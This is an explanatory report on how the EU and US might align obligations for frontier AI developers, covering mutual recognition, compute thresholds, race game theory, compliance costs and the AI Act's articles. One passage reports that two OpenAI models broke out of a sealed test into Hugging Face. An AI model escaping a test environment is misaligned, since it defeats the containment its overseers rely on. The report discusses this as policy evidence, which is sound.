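# Equal obligations and mutually recognised safeguards for frontier AI in the European Union and the United States

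## What is proposed, and the two systems it would join

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model is one that a developer trains once and other firms then put to many uses, from chatbots to medical software. American companies build most frontier models, and people and firms in Europe use them. The European Union and the United States hold the developers to different rules.

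Some proposals to close that gap would give developers equal obligations on both sides of the Atlantic. Others would keep both sets of rules and have each side accept the safeguards that the other requires, along with the tests and audits behind them. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as testing it before release, limiting who may use it, or protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief would need to copy). As of December 2026, the EU and the US have concluded no agreement of either kind. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, continues to seek an international agreement despite American resistance.

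### Who builds the models and who supervises them

Few companies develop frontier AI. Trump administration officials met the signatories of a White House safety accord on 3 December 2026, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the signatories as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Five of them develop frontier models, and the sixth, Nvidia, is chiefly a chipmaker. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral AI of France. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that Mistral was one of eight companies that pledged in the same week to work together on European AI projects.

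Europeans felt their dependence on American AI in June 2026, when US authorities forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models on national security grounds. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, as then telling the G7 leaders that "we use each other's trusted technology". With frontier models, however, it is mostly Europe that uses American technology.

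A single statute, the AI Act, covers all EU member states, and a single body, the Commission's AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. Brookings' *Regulating general-purpose AI*, written in spring 2024, sets out the office's powers to demand information from developers, compel model evaluations, request corrective action and impose fines. The Act's strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its legal category for the most capable models. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Commission has begun to use its right to request information, asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The same newsletter describes an open letter in which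 The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties still rest on developers' own declarations, so the EU needs more capacity to verify them.

The United States has no such central supervisor, and its binding law comes from the states. According to Tam's *United States*, California's statute took effect in January 2026, New York's follows in January 2027, Illinois requires yearly independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law. California's statute requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them.

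The federal government has a testing centre, CAISSI, inside the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and CAISI until autumn 2026. Its current name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence; "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally.

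The White House itself relies on the accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary text on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Associated Press notes that the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies' compliance. So the AI Office has no obvious US counterpart. CAISSI has the technical role but lacks comparable powers to compel companies, and the states have binding laws but cannot make treaties.

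### Four degrees of alignment

A simple example using stepladders illustrates the ways two jurisdictions can bring their rules together. Suppose European law requires a stepladder to hold 200 kilograms, American law requires 150 (the figures are invented), and manufacturers on each side want to sell in both markets.

Harmonisation means making the rules the same or nearly the same. If both legislatures set the same load, say 180 kilograms, one design satisfies both laws. The manufacturer may still need a second test, because each authority can insist on a report from its own laboratory. For frontier AI, harmonisation would mean that both laws cover the same models and impose the same duties. Rules can also converge without an agreement. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, argues that the US is reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU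 tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*).

Under mutual recognition, Europe keeps its 200-kilogram test load and the United States keeps its 150, and each side accepts the other's tests, certificates or approvals. A narrow agreement covers only conformity assessment, the legal term for the procedure that shows a product or organisation meets a legal requirement. An American laboratory tests the ladder at the European load of 200 kilograms, and European authorities trust its certificate. A broader agreement lets a ladder that has passed only the American test be sold in Europe, and the reverse. The difference is large, because the narrow agreement keeps the 200-kilogram requirement for every ladder sold in Europe. For AI, the AI Office might accept an American auditor's report on whether a developer meets European duties, or it might accept that the developer meets American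 duties instead.

Equivalence is a decision by one jurisdiction, often made unilaterally, that complying with another's rules counts as complying with its own. For example, the Commission could conclude that the American limit of 150 kilograms is safe enough and declare American-approved ladders lawful in Europe. The United States would not have to offer anything in return, and the Commission could later change its mind. An equivalence decision for AI might treat a safety framework published under California's law as meeting the matching duty in the AI Act.

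The two sides can also share technical standards and keep separate laws. For a load test on a step, they agree where to place the weight, how many minutes to leave it there, and how much bending counts as failure. Each side still sets its own required load and grants its own approvals, so the manufacturer may well test twice, but a reading taken in Ohio can be interpreted the same way in Lyon. The AI counterpart of the loading rig is the test harness, the software, tools and settings through which evaluators run a model. The harness affects both the results and which errors the test can catch. Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps), told Associated Press that older methods check only whether an agent booked the right flight, and so miss a serious mistake made on the way. He also said that there is not yet a standard process for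 testing how safely agents act in the real world.

Sharing standards requires the least from either legislature, and the two governments started there. Their Trade and Technology Council gave AI standards to a working group at its first meeting. The USTR's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021) made all such cooperation "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy" of both sides. EU countries raised the same worry about autonomy in November 2026 over an American plan to widen Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

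### What "level" can mean

A level playing field is a condition in which competing developers bear equal obligations, wherever they are based. Harmonisation, mutual recognition, equivalence and shared standards are means to that aim, but each can be fully in place while obligations remain unequal. Suppose the European Union requires ladders to hold 200 kilograms and the United States requires 180. The two could harmonise their laws at 180 kilograms and only one of them send inspectors. Under the bolder kind of mutual recognition, in which each side accepts products approved under the other's rules, every manufacturer has a reason to seek approval in the United States, and those that built for 200 kilograms have wasted the extra money. If the Commission alone grants equivalence, American firms can sell their cheaper ladders in Europe while their European rivals must still build to the higher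 requirement. A shared standard for measuring how far a ladder bends would leave the difference in required loads unchanged.

People who call for a level playing field also disagree, often without noticing, about which developers should be on equal terms. Europeans usually compare European developers with American ones. When EU telecoms ministers met on 1 December 2026, the Greek minister Dimitris Papastergiou asked that the AI Act be applied effectively, within a framework that does not place a one-sided burden on European innovation, as Newsit's *Παπαστεργίου* reports.

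Others compare large developers with small ones. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that inconsistent requirements burden smaller businesses most, and that some services may leave states where compliance is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His industry wants a single national rule, but the economic argument is plausible because an audit costs much the same whatever the client's revenue. Legislators tend to respond by imposing unequal obligations to make the burdens more equal. A Utah bill that failed in 2026 would have put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*).

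A further comparison is between developers who adopt safeguards and those who do not. A company that holds a model back for two months of testing gives its rivals two extra months to compete, and those rivals may be in the same city. The Commission raises this concern when it warns that fierce competition is pushing companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Uuk. A measure that makes developers more equal on one comparison can make them less equal on another. For example, exempting small developers evens out costs between small and large companies, but it also lets a small developer with a very capable model skip the precautions that its larger competitors pay for.

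### Training compute as a threshold

Any rule for frontier developers needs a test of who counts as one, and the usual test is training compute: the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training the model. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights afterwards. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. Double the weights and the figure is 1.8 × 10^25.

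Those two models fall on either side of the threshold in the AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Act uses compute because, as Brookings explains, models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, whereas dangerous capabilities can be found only by testing an existing model, and training at this scale is expensive enough that most companies fall below the threshold. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and because better training methods get more ability out of the same number of operations, a fixed threshold covers a different class of model each year. The Act therefore lets the EU update the threshold and designate models by other criteria, such as the number of users or the degree of autonomy.

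American drafters have preferred a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order used that figure for its reporting duties until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Utah bill used it, and so does the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US House of Representatives. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be subject to the EU's strictest duties but fall outside the FRONTIER Act.

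### Pre-emption, and where a law attaches

Federal law can pre-empt, or displace, US state law only through a statute or a rule based on one. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, therefore works indirectly, by directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withholding some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws are "onerous". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

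Congress does have that authority, and how it uses it would decide which American rules Europe has to compare with its own. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. That would leave the Commission one American rulebook to assess in those three areas, where it now has only state laws. A revision outlined in November 2026 would adopt "floor preemption", which lets state laws survive if they are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Commission would then have to assess a national minimum and any stricter state rules.

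Laws also differ in whether they regulate the products sold in a market or the producers based in a territory. The AI Act takes the first approach and applies to any provider of general-purpose models operating within the EU, wherever it is based. OpenAI and Mistral therefore already have the same duties for comparable models they offer there, without any transatlantic agreement, which somewhat weakens the complaint that European rules handicap European firms. According to Brookings, the Act does not cover models used for research and development before release. The government of the country where a developer is based can regulate a model at that stage, and can also decide who abroad receives it, as Anthropic's European customers found in June.

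### From Pittsburgh to the accord's first deadlines

- 29 September 2021: The Trade and Technology Council holds its first meeting, in Pittsburgh.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order with reporting duties for developers of the largest models.
- March 2024: The European Parliament approves the AI Act.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
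- 17 June 2026: Von der Leyen calls at the G7 summit in Evian for the EU and the US to be "strong partners" in AI.
- September 2026: Six American companies sign the voluntary White House accord.
- 13 November 2026: EU leaders hold their first in-depth discussion of AI and plan to revisit its governance in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).
- 3 December 2026: The accord's signatories agree to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, CNA reports.

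## The case for equal obligations, and the case against

The main argument for equal obligations is that a developer that tests a model before release loses time to its rivals unless they have to do the same testing. Supporters also point to the expense of complying with two sets of rules, and to the harm that a badly guarded model can do in countries with no authority over its developer.

### Two developers and a penalty

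Suppose two developers, A and B, sell similar models and must each decide whether to keep their safeguards. If both keep them, each gets 8 (the numbers are invented and stand for whatever the developers value). If only one drops them, it releases earlier and gets 11, while the other gets 3. If both drop them, neither gains a lead, customers trust both less, and each gets 6.

If B keeps its safeguards, A gets 8 by keeping its own and 11 by dropping them. If B drops its safeguards, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 6 by dropping them. Either way, A gets 3 more by dropping its safeguards, and the same is true for B. So both drop them and get 6, although both would prefer 8. This can happen without either being reckless. Game theorists call it a prisoner's dilemma.

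A penalty reverses the choice if its expected cost is above 3. The expected cost is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a fine of 10 with a 40% chance of detection has an expected cost of 4. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

| What the developers do | No penalty | Expected penalty of 4 on both | Expected penalty of 4 on A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep safeguards | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
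| A keeps, B drops | 3, 11 | 3, 7 | 3, 11 |
| A drops, B keeps | 11, 3 | 7, 3 | 7, 3 |
| Both drop safeguards | 6, 6 | 2, 2 | 2, 6 |
| **Where they end up** | **both drop** | **both keep** | **A keeps, B drops** |

When the penalty applies to both developers, one that drops its safeguards gets 7 instead of 8 if its rival keeps them, and 2 instead of 3 if its rival drops them. Both therefore keep their safeguards, and each gets 8 with no fine to pay. A penalty of 2 would leave them worse off than no penalty, because each would still do better by dropping its safeguards, and both would end up with 4.

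When only A is liable, A keeps its safeguards and B drops them. The law has some benefit, because it makes one of the two models safer. But A gets 3, half of what it had without the law, so it has good reason to lobby for repeal or to move. B gets 11, so it has a strong reason to defend the one-sided law. Both developers would prefer a penalty on both to no penalty, so a company can sincerely ask for regulation as long as its rivals are regulated too.

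### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a version with any number of teams. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. That system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

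If no team knows how capable anyone is, each weighs two small effects. Cutting safety by a sliver ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The same cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, but this matters to the team's choice only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The two effects balance when

s = μ / (e × n),

with s never going above 1. For μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams the level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. If two teams have only half the enmity, they take full precautions.

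In this model, the risk of disaster rises from a half to two thirds once the two fully hostile teams learn how capable they both are, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. This is a problem for any proposal that begins with sharing test results. However, the teams in the model learn only about each other's capabilities, not how careful each team is, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Governments could try to share evidence about safeguards and keep capability scores confidential, although one evaluation often reveals both.

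There is no regulator in that model. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, look at what could change the developers' incentives. In their version of the two-developer game, a developer should keep its safeguards if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where p is its estimate of the chance that the other will do the same. The letters are its results when both are careful (a), when it alone is careful (b), when it alone is careless (c) and when both are careless (d). With 8, 3, 11 and 6, the left side comes to 3 + 5p and the right to 6 + 5p. No value of p satisfies that, so trust alone cannot help. Now suppose customers desert a developer that cuts corners alone, and it gets 7 instead of 11. The right side becomes 6 + p, and the condition holds whenever p is above 0.75. Audits and shared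 incident reports can then do some good even without a fine, since they give each developer grounds for confidence in the other. But something else has to shrink the reward for cheating first.

Fines and liability directly reduce what a company gains by neglecting safety to release a product early. Askell and colleagues think this is the most likely reason why drug companies, which also gain from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They doubt that one country can do the same for AI. Private AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so national regulation could lead governments to compete for them without making anyone more careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar point, that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom but has trouble doing so beyond a country's borders.

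The argument depends on there being a reward for being first. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate one but admit that it may not exist, because late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If leading is worth little, a developer gains less than 3 by dropping safeguards, and a common rule is less necessary.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. The experiment paired volunteers, who chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player one step forward. Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but added to their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found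 no difference. In later, exploratory analyses of 338 players, the opponent's last move mattered most. In the fullest analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after their opponent had chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was less robust.

Volunteers in a game may not behave as companies with lawyers would. Still, their copying is consistent with carelessness spreading between rivals, which supports rules that cover both rivals. Their indifference between 60% and 90% fits less well with the two-developer game, where the outcome depends on the size of the penalty.

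### Paying twice for the same safeguard

A developer that sells in both the European Union and the United States may have to prove the same thing to two authorities. Suppose the European paperwork and tests cost 5, the American ones cost 4, and 3 of each pays for identical work. Satisfying each authority separately costs 9. If each authority accepts the shared work done for the other, the total falls to 6 without weakening any safeguard. The saving depends on how much the two sets of requirements overlap, so even an expensive law offers little saving if it has little in common with the other side's.

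Neither developers nor regulators seem to have published a measured cost of complying with the rules for frontier models, though there are forecasts. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, or €70,000 to €1.34 million for a €100 million model. The estimate was based on the strictest draft then under negotiation, and The Future Society used it to argue for tighter rules.

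*How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". It then asks ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to estimate, in the role of compliance officers, the hours needed, but their answers are also not measurements. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* finds nothing about cost in the EU's Code of Practice except that work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

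The documentation needed under EU and US rules probably overlaps a good deal. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, drafted a single safety framework with passages drawn from both the EU Code and SB 53, California's frontier AI law. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft of the Code with the public documents of more than a dozen companies and found precedents for various measures. A company that already follows some of the Code's measures pays only for the rest, so the full cost of a safeguard overstates the cost the law adds.

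Delay could cost developers more than paperwork does. The White House's voluntary framework for testing new models includes a 30-day government review before release, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). If a second government wanted its own 30 days after the first had finished, the developer would lose another month to its rivals. If the two governments recognised each other's tests, the developer would save that month, which may be worth far more than €1.34 million when competitors are close.

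### Harm on the other side of the border

Governments mostly count the harm that falls on their own people. A safeguard might cost 10 and prevent harm worth 6 in the developer's own country and 9 elsewhere. The home government would not require it, since it would be paying 10 to save 6, even though the two sides together would gain 5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build systems in one jurisdiction, people use them in others, and the damage may occur in yet another. The report adds that, without coordination, firms can also move to escape stricter rules.

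European market rules cannot cover every harm from frontier AI. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its leading models had broken out of a sealed test and into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). Because the harm came from a test in a California laboratory rather than a product on sale, a law that applies when a company offers its model in Europe does little against such an accident.

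This argument supports good enough safeguards wherever developers work, rather than equal ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that coordination does not need identical regulation everywhere, but that governments must attend to the gaps that cross-border development and use create. Because American companies build most frontier models, Europeans have more to gain from American safeguards than Americans have from European ones, which may explain some of the difference in enthusiasm.

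### Who asks for equal terms

The phrase "equal playing field" is used for very different requests. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* reports, citing one unnamed source, that in July 2026 the Trump administration was weighing a joint pitch from OpenAI and Anthropic for "an equal playing field" in its testing framework. The two companies wanted the framework to cover all highly capable models, whether closed (available only through the developer's own service) or open (anyone can download the weights). Their request was for equal treatment of closed and open models and did not concern Europe.

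The safety argument for this is that once a developer has released a model's weights, it can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Both companies also have a commercial reason, since they earn their money from closed models. The administration did not take their advice. The framework it showed companies in August covers only closed models, though Mitchell reports that officials were still considering whether to add open ones. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that a closed-only framework "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, TechCentral.ie reports. Equal treatment as the two companies proposed it could have brought Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, into an American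 review, because Mistral makes open models.

Agreement that rules should be equal did not settle how strict they should be. Axios reports that Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill that included independent testing every six months and would let the state's attorney general sue, while OpenAI endorsed a version without either provision.

Recitals explain the purpose of a law's binding articles. Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever the model was trained. The stated reason is to keep a level playing field, so that no provider gains an advantage in Europe by training under laxer copyright rules elsewhere. This European standard applies to everyone who sells these models in Europe and does not require American consent.

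Cédric O, a French negotiator of the EU's earlier digital laws, wanted the United States to agree to a common framework. Writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, he called one "necessary to ensure fair competition among businesses" and pointed to banking, where firms already work under common rules. The EU would have to pause its AI law, and the United States would have to find a bipartisan majority in Congress. He thought the European Parliament's version of the EU law amounted to a de facto ban on developing large language models in Europe. The EU did not pause its law, and Congress has not passed a law establishing a common framework.

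The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, made a similar complaint but gave nearly the opposite advice. Its *Regulate or stagnate* (2025) argues that the trouble in the global AI market is a lack of common rules, not an excess, and that good rules give corporations and start-ups clear conditions and a level playing field. It advises the EU to work with Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea rather than wait for Washington.

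### Two complaints about one law

Americans and Europeans both say that the AI Act puts their own companies at a disadvantage. The American case comes from *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Nagrath accepts that the Act applies to any provider whose models reach users in the EU, but argues that American firms bear most of the cost because they supply most of those models. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the 10^25 threshold, seven are American and one is European, and American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic.

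This shows that American companies dominate the market, not that the law discriminates against them. A manufacturer that sells 95 of every 100 ladders will pay most of the ladder-testing fees, and nobody would call the fees unfair for that reason.

Nagrath's argument about fines is stronger. The Act sets the maximum as a share of worldwide turnover, up to 7% for the most serious violations. Microsoft's turnover was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, so the ceiling would be about $19.7 billion, more than the $13 billion a year that she gives for its whole AI business. A company with the same AI revenue and no other products would risk at most $0.9 billion. In the two-developer game, a penalty has to exceed what a developer gains by dropping its safeguards, and Microsoft's sales of office software don't affect that gain. However, a lead in AI brings gains worldwide, and a fine limited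 to a share of European AI revenue might be too small to outweigh them. Basing the maximum on worldwide turnover is a crude way to allow a large enough fine, and the regulator can still impose a smaller one.

She adds that Chinese firms, which sell little in Europe, don't face a comparable burden and can spend the money on catching up. This is a mild form of the argument that a country becomes more secure by racing ahead without safety measures, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) sets out and disputes.

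European critics argue that the rules hold back growth. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act and the Code, citing complexity and competitiveness. At about the same time, Google warned that the Code could slow AI in Europe, but it signed the Code, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta had not signed by August, but it still has to comply with the Act.

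Every company in the EU market has the same duties, so the two sides' complaints about each other cannot both be right there. A European company can still be worse off in one respect, because it usually starts by selling at home, where the Act applies from its first day, whereas an American company can grow large under lighter rules and enter Europe once it can afford a compliance department. This disadvantage is smaller for general-purpose models, since most companies fall below the compute threshold for the stricter duties. It is larger for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, for instance in health care or employment, because a small company can build one and, as Nagrath notes, these systems face the Act's strictest requirements.

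A rule that applies to everyone who sells in the EU gives them all the same legal duties in that market. Enforcement is still uneven if the AI Office has to rely on what developers declare, and the rule does not cover unreleased models or sales outside Europe. A transatlantic agreement would add fairly little to fairness among sellers in Europe. Its supporters have a better case when they point to these gaps and to duplicated work.

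### Could European rules spread by themselves?

An agreement may be unnecessary, because EU rules can spread beyond the EU without one. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this spread the "Brussels effect", and *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied her work to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. The effect is de facto when companies change the products they sell abroad, and de jure when other governments copy the law.

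Whether companies extend European rules to the rest of the world depends largely on the cost of making two versions. A manufacturer that designs a ladder to hold 200 kilograms for Europe may find it cheaper to sell that design everywhere, so Americans get stronger ladders without an American law. Siegmann and Anderljung list four other conditions: a market too large to abandon, rules stricter than elsewhere, a capable regulator, and customers who will not leave when compliance raises the price or lowers the quality. Europe's data protection law met these conditions reasonably well, and Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study in which 58% of popular websites offered users in the United States the European rights to erase their data and take it elsewhere.

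For AI, much depends on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. If a European rule affected the training data, a developer would need a second training run to make a laxer version for the United States, and would probably sell the European version everywhere. But it could switch on a notice in Europe alone telling users that they are talking to a chatbot. Siegmann and Anderljung expected such notices to have only a very weak effect outside Europe, but thought an effect likely for some general-purpose models if compliance required changes to training. The same reasoning can be applied to the safeguards in force today. A company that protects its model's weights from theft protects them for customers everywhere, but it can filter the model's answers in only one region.

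They thought the US federal government was much less likely to copy EU law, and that it was more plausible that California would. California has since passed a frontier AI law, while Congress has not. This fits the forecast but doesn't prove it because, as they note, it is hard to tell whether one legislature copied another or both responded to the same problem.

The Brussels effect can thus achieve part of what an agreement would, without one. In the game, a developer keeps its safeguards worldwide when running a separate, careless version would cost more than the 3 it gains. The effect does not reduce duplicate paperwork or give the AI Office access to an unreleased model, and it lasts only as long as the company wants to sell in Europe and finds one version cheaper than two.

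### Incumbents, shared mistakes and experiments

Critics' first objection to equal rules is that established companies could use rules meant to protect the public to keep competitors out. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who say that the push for scrutiny of open models could amount to this kind of regulatory capture. The way Washington prepared its framework did not ease this concern. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), and smaller and open-source laboratories fear a market that favours closed, "government-approved" models.

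The usual reply is that thresholds exempt small companies, and that a rule can be right even if its supporters profit from it. Both points are fair, but neither addresses the harder case of open models. If every developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model, a closed developer can comply by switching off its service, but an open developer can never comply because the weights are already on other people's computers. The rule would in effect ban open models. That may be justified, but the rule's supporters should then defend it as a ban. A company shows good faith more clearly when it supports rules that are expensive for itself, as Anthropic's version of the Massachusetts bill would have been.

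Concerns about capture and safety can also conflict. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, fewer teams usually means less danger, so a rule that drove out small developers could lower the risk of disaster while making the market worse for customers. Openness has other benefits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". Kyle Chan of Brookings reads the exemption for open models as a sign that the administration fears "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

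A second objection is that if both sides adopt the same rule, they also share its errors. Suppose the European and American tests each miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time, independently of each other. A model with that ability would pass both tests 4% of the time, compared with 20% for a single common test and 36% if approval by either side is enough and the developer can try both. Real tests share many blind spots, so the true differences would be smaller, but the order would stay the same. The duplication that companies complain about therefore gives regulators a second chance to catch a dangerous model. This is a strong argument against accepting the other side's rules in place of one's own, but a much weaker one against accepting test results from its laboratories, since the model must still meet both sides' requirements.

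Regulators can also put a rule in the wrong place. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it. A weak safety requirement on the specialist alone can leave the final product less safe than it would be with no requirement. In one example, this happened in two of the three domains. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) finds that penalising all risk-taking can also produce socially unwanted results. It proposes letting developers choose whether to pledge safe conduct and penalising only those who break a pledge. The White House accord includes pledges but so far has no known penalty for breaking them.

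Separate regimes can also learn from each other by trying different rules, which a common rule would prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists less regulatory experimentation among the costs of coordination, along with lost sovereignty and slow negotiations. Some of this learning already happens. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models and who has worked with the EU and UK governments, told Axios that researchers there start from a specific threat, such as a biological weapon, and measure how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. The EU also wants several independent checks, while the United States relies mainly on internal or industry standards, and somebody could compare the results in a few years.

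Europe and the United States could learn from separate regulatory experiments only if they measured the same things. If they count different kinds of incidents, nobody can tell which regime prevented more. They therefore need some common measurements, though not common laws. This learning also depends on failures that people can survive and correct. That is a reasonable assumption for most chatbot faults, but a poor one when an AI system helps someone build a biological weapon.

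## What each side already requires of frontier developers

As of December 2026, two laws bind frontier developers: the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start only in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The US federal government runs a voluntary review of new models, and six companies have signed the White House accord, but neither creates a legal duty.

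### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the EU market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Article 51 defines which models pose systemic risk. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the compute threshold, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. Article 53 covers documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data for general-purpose models of any size. Article 54 requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

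Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets safety duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the models and their hardware against intruders.

Article 55 is short, and the Code of Practice supplies the detail. One of the Code's three chapters, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, turns Article 55 into ten commitments. The other two cover transparency and copyright. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta has the same duties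 under Article 55 but must find its own way to show that it meets them.

Four of the five frontier developers that signed the White House accord have also accepted the EU's safety chapter. A Californian company that has promised to follow that chapter would find it hard to argue that it is unworkable.

### The June order and the White House accord

In spring 2026, the White House briefly considered requiring the most capable models to pass a government review before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model that April, after which the review was considered. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. President Trump's executive order in June set up only a voluntary framework, under which companies can give the government early access to their models.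 By then CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, had testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

In the same month, the government did use binding export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's latest models. These controls determine who may use a model, but they do not require the developer to adopt any particular safeguard.

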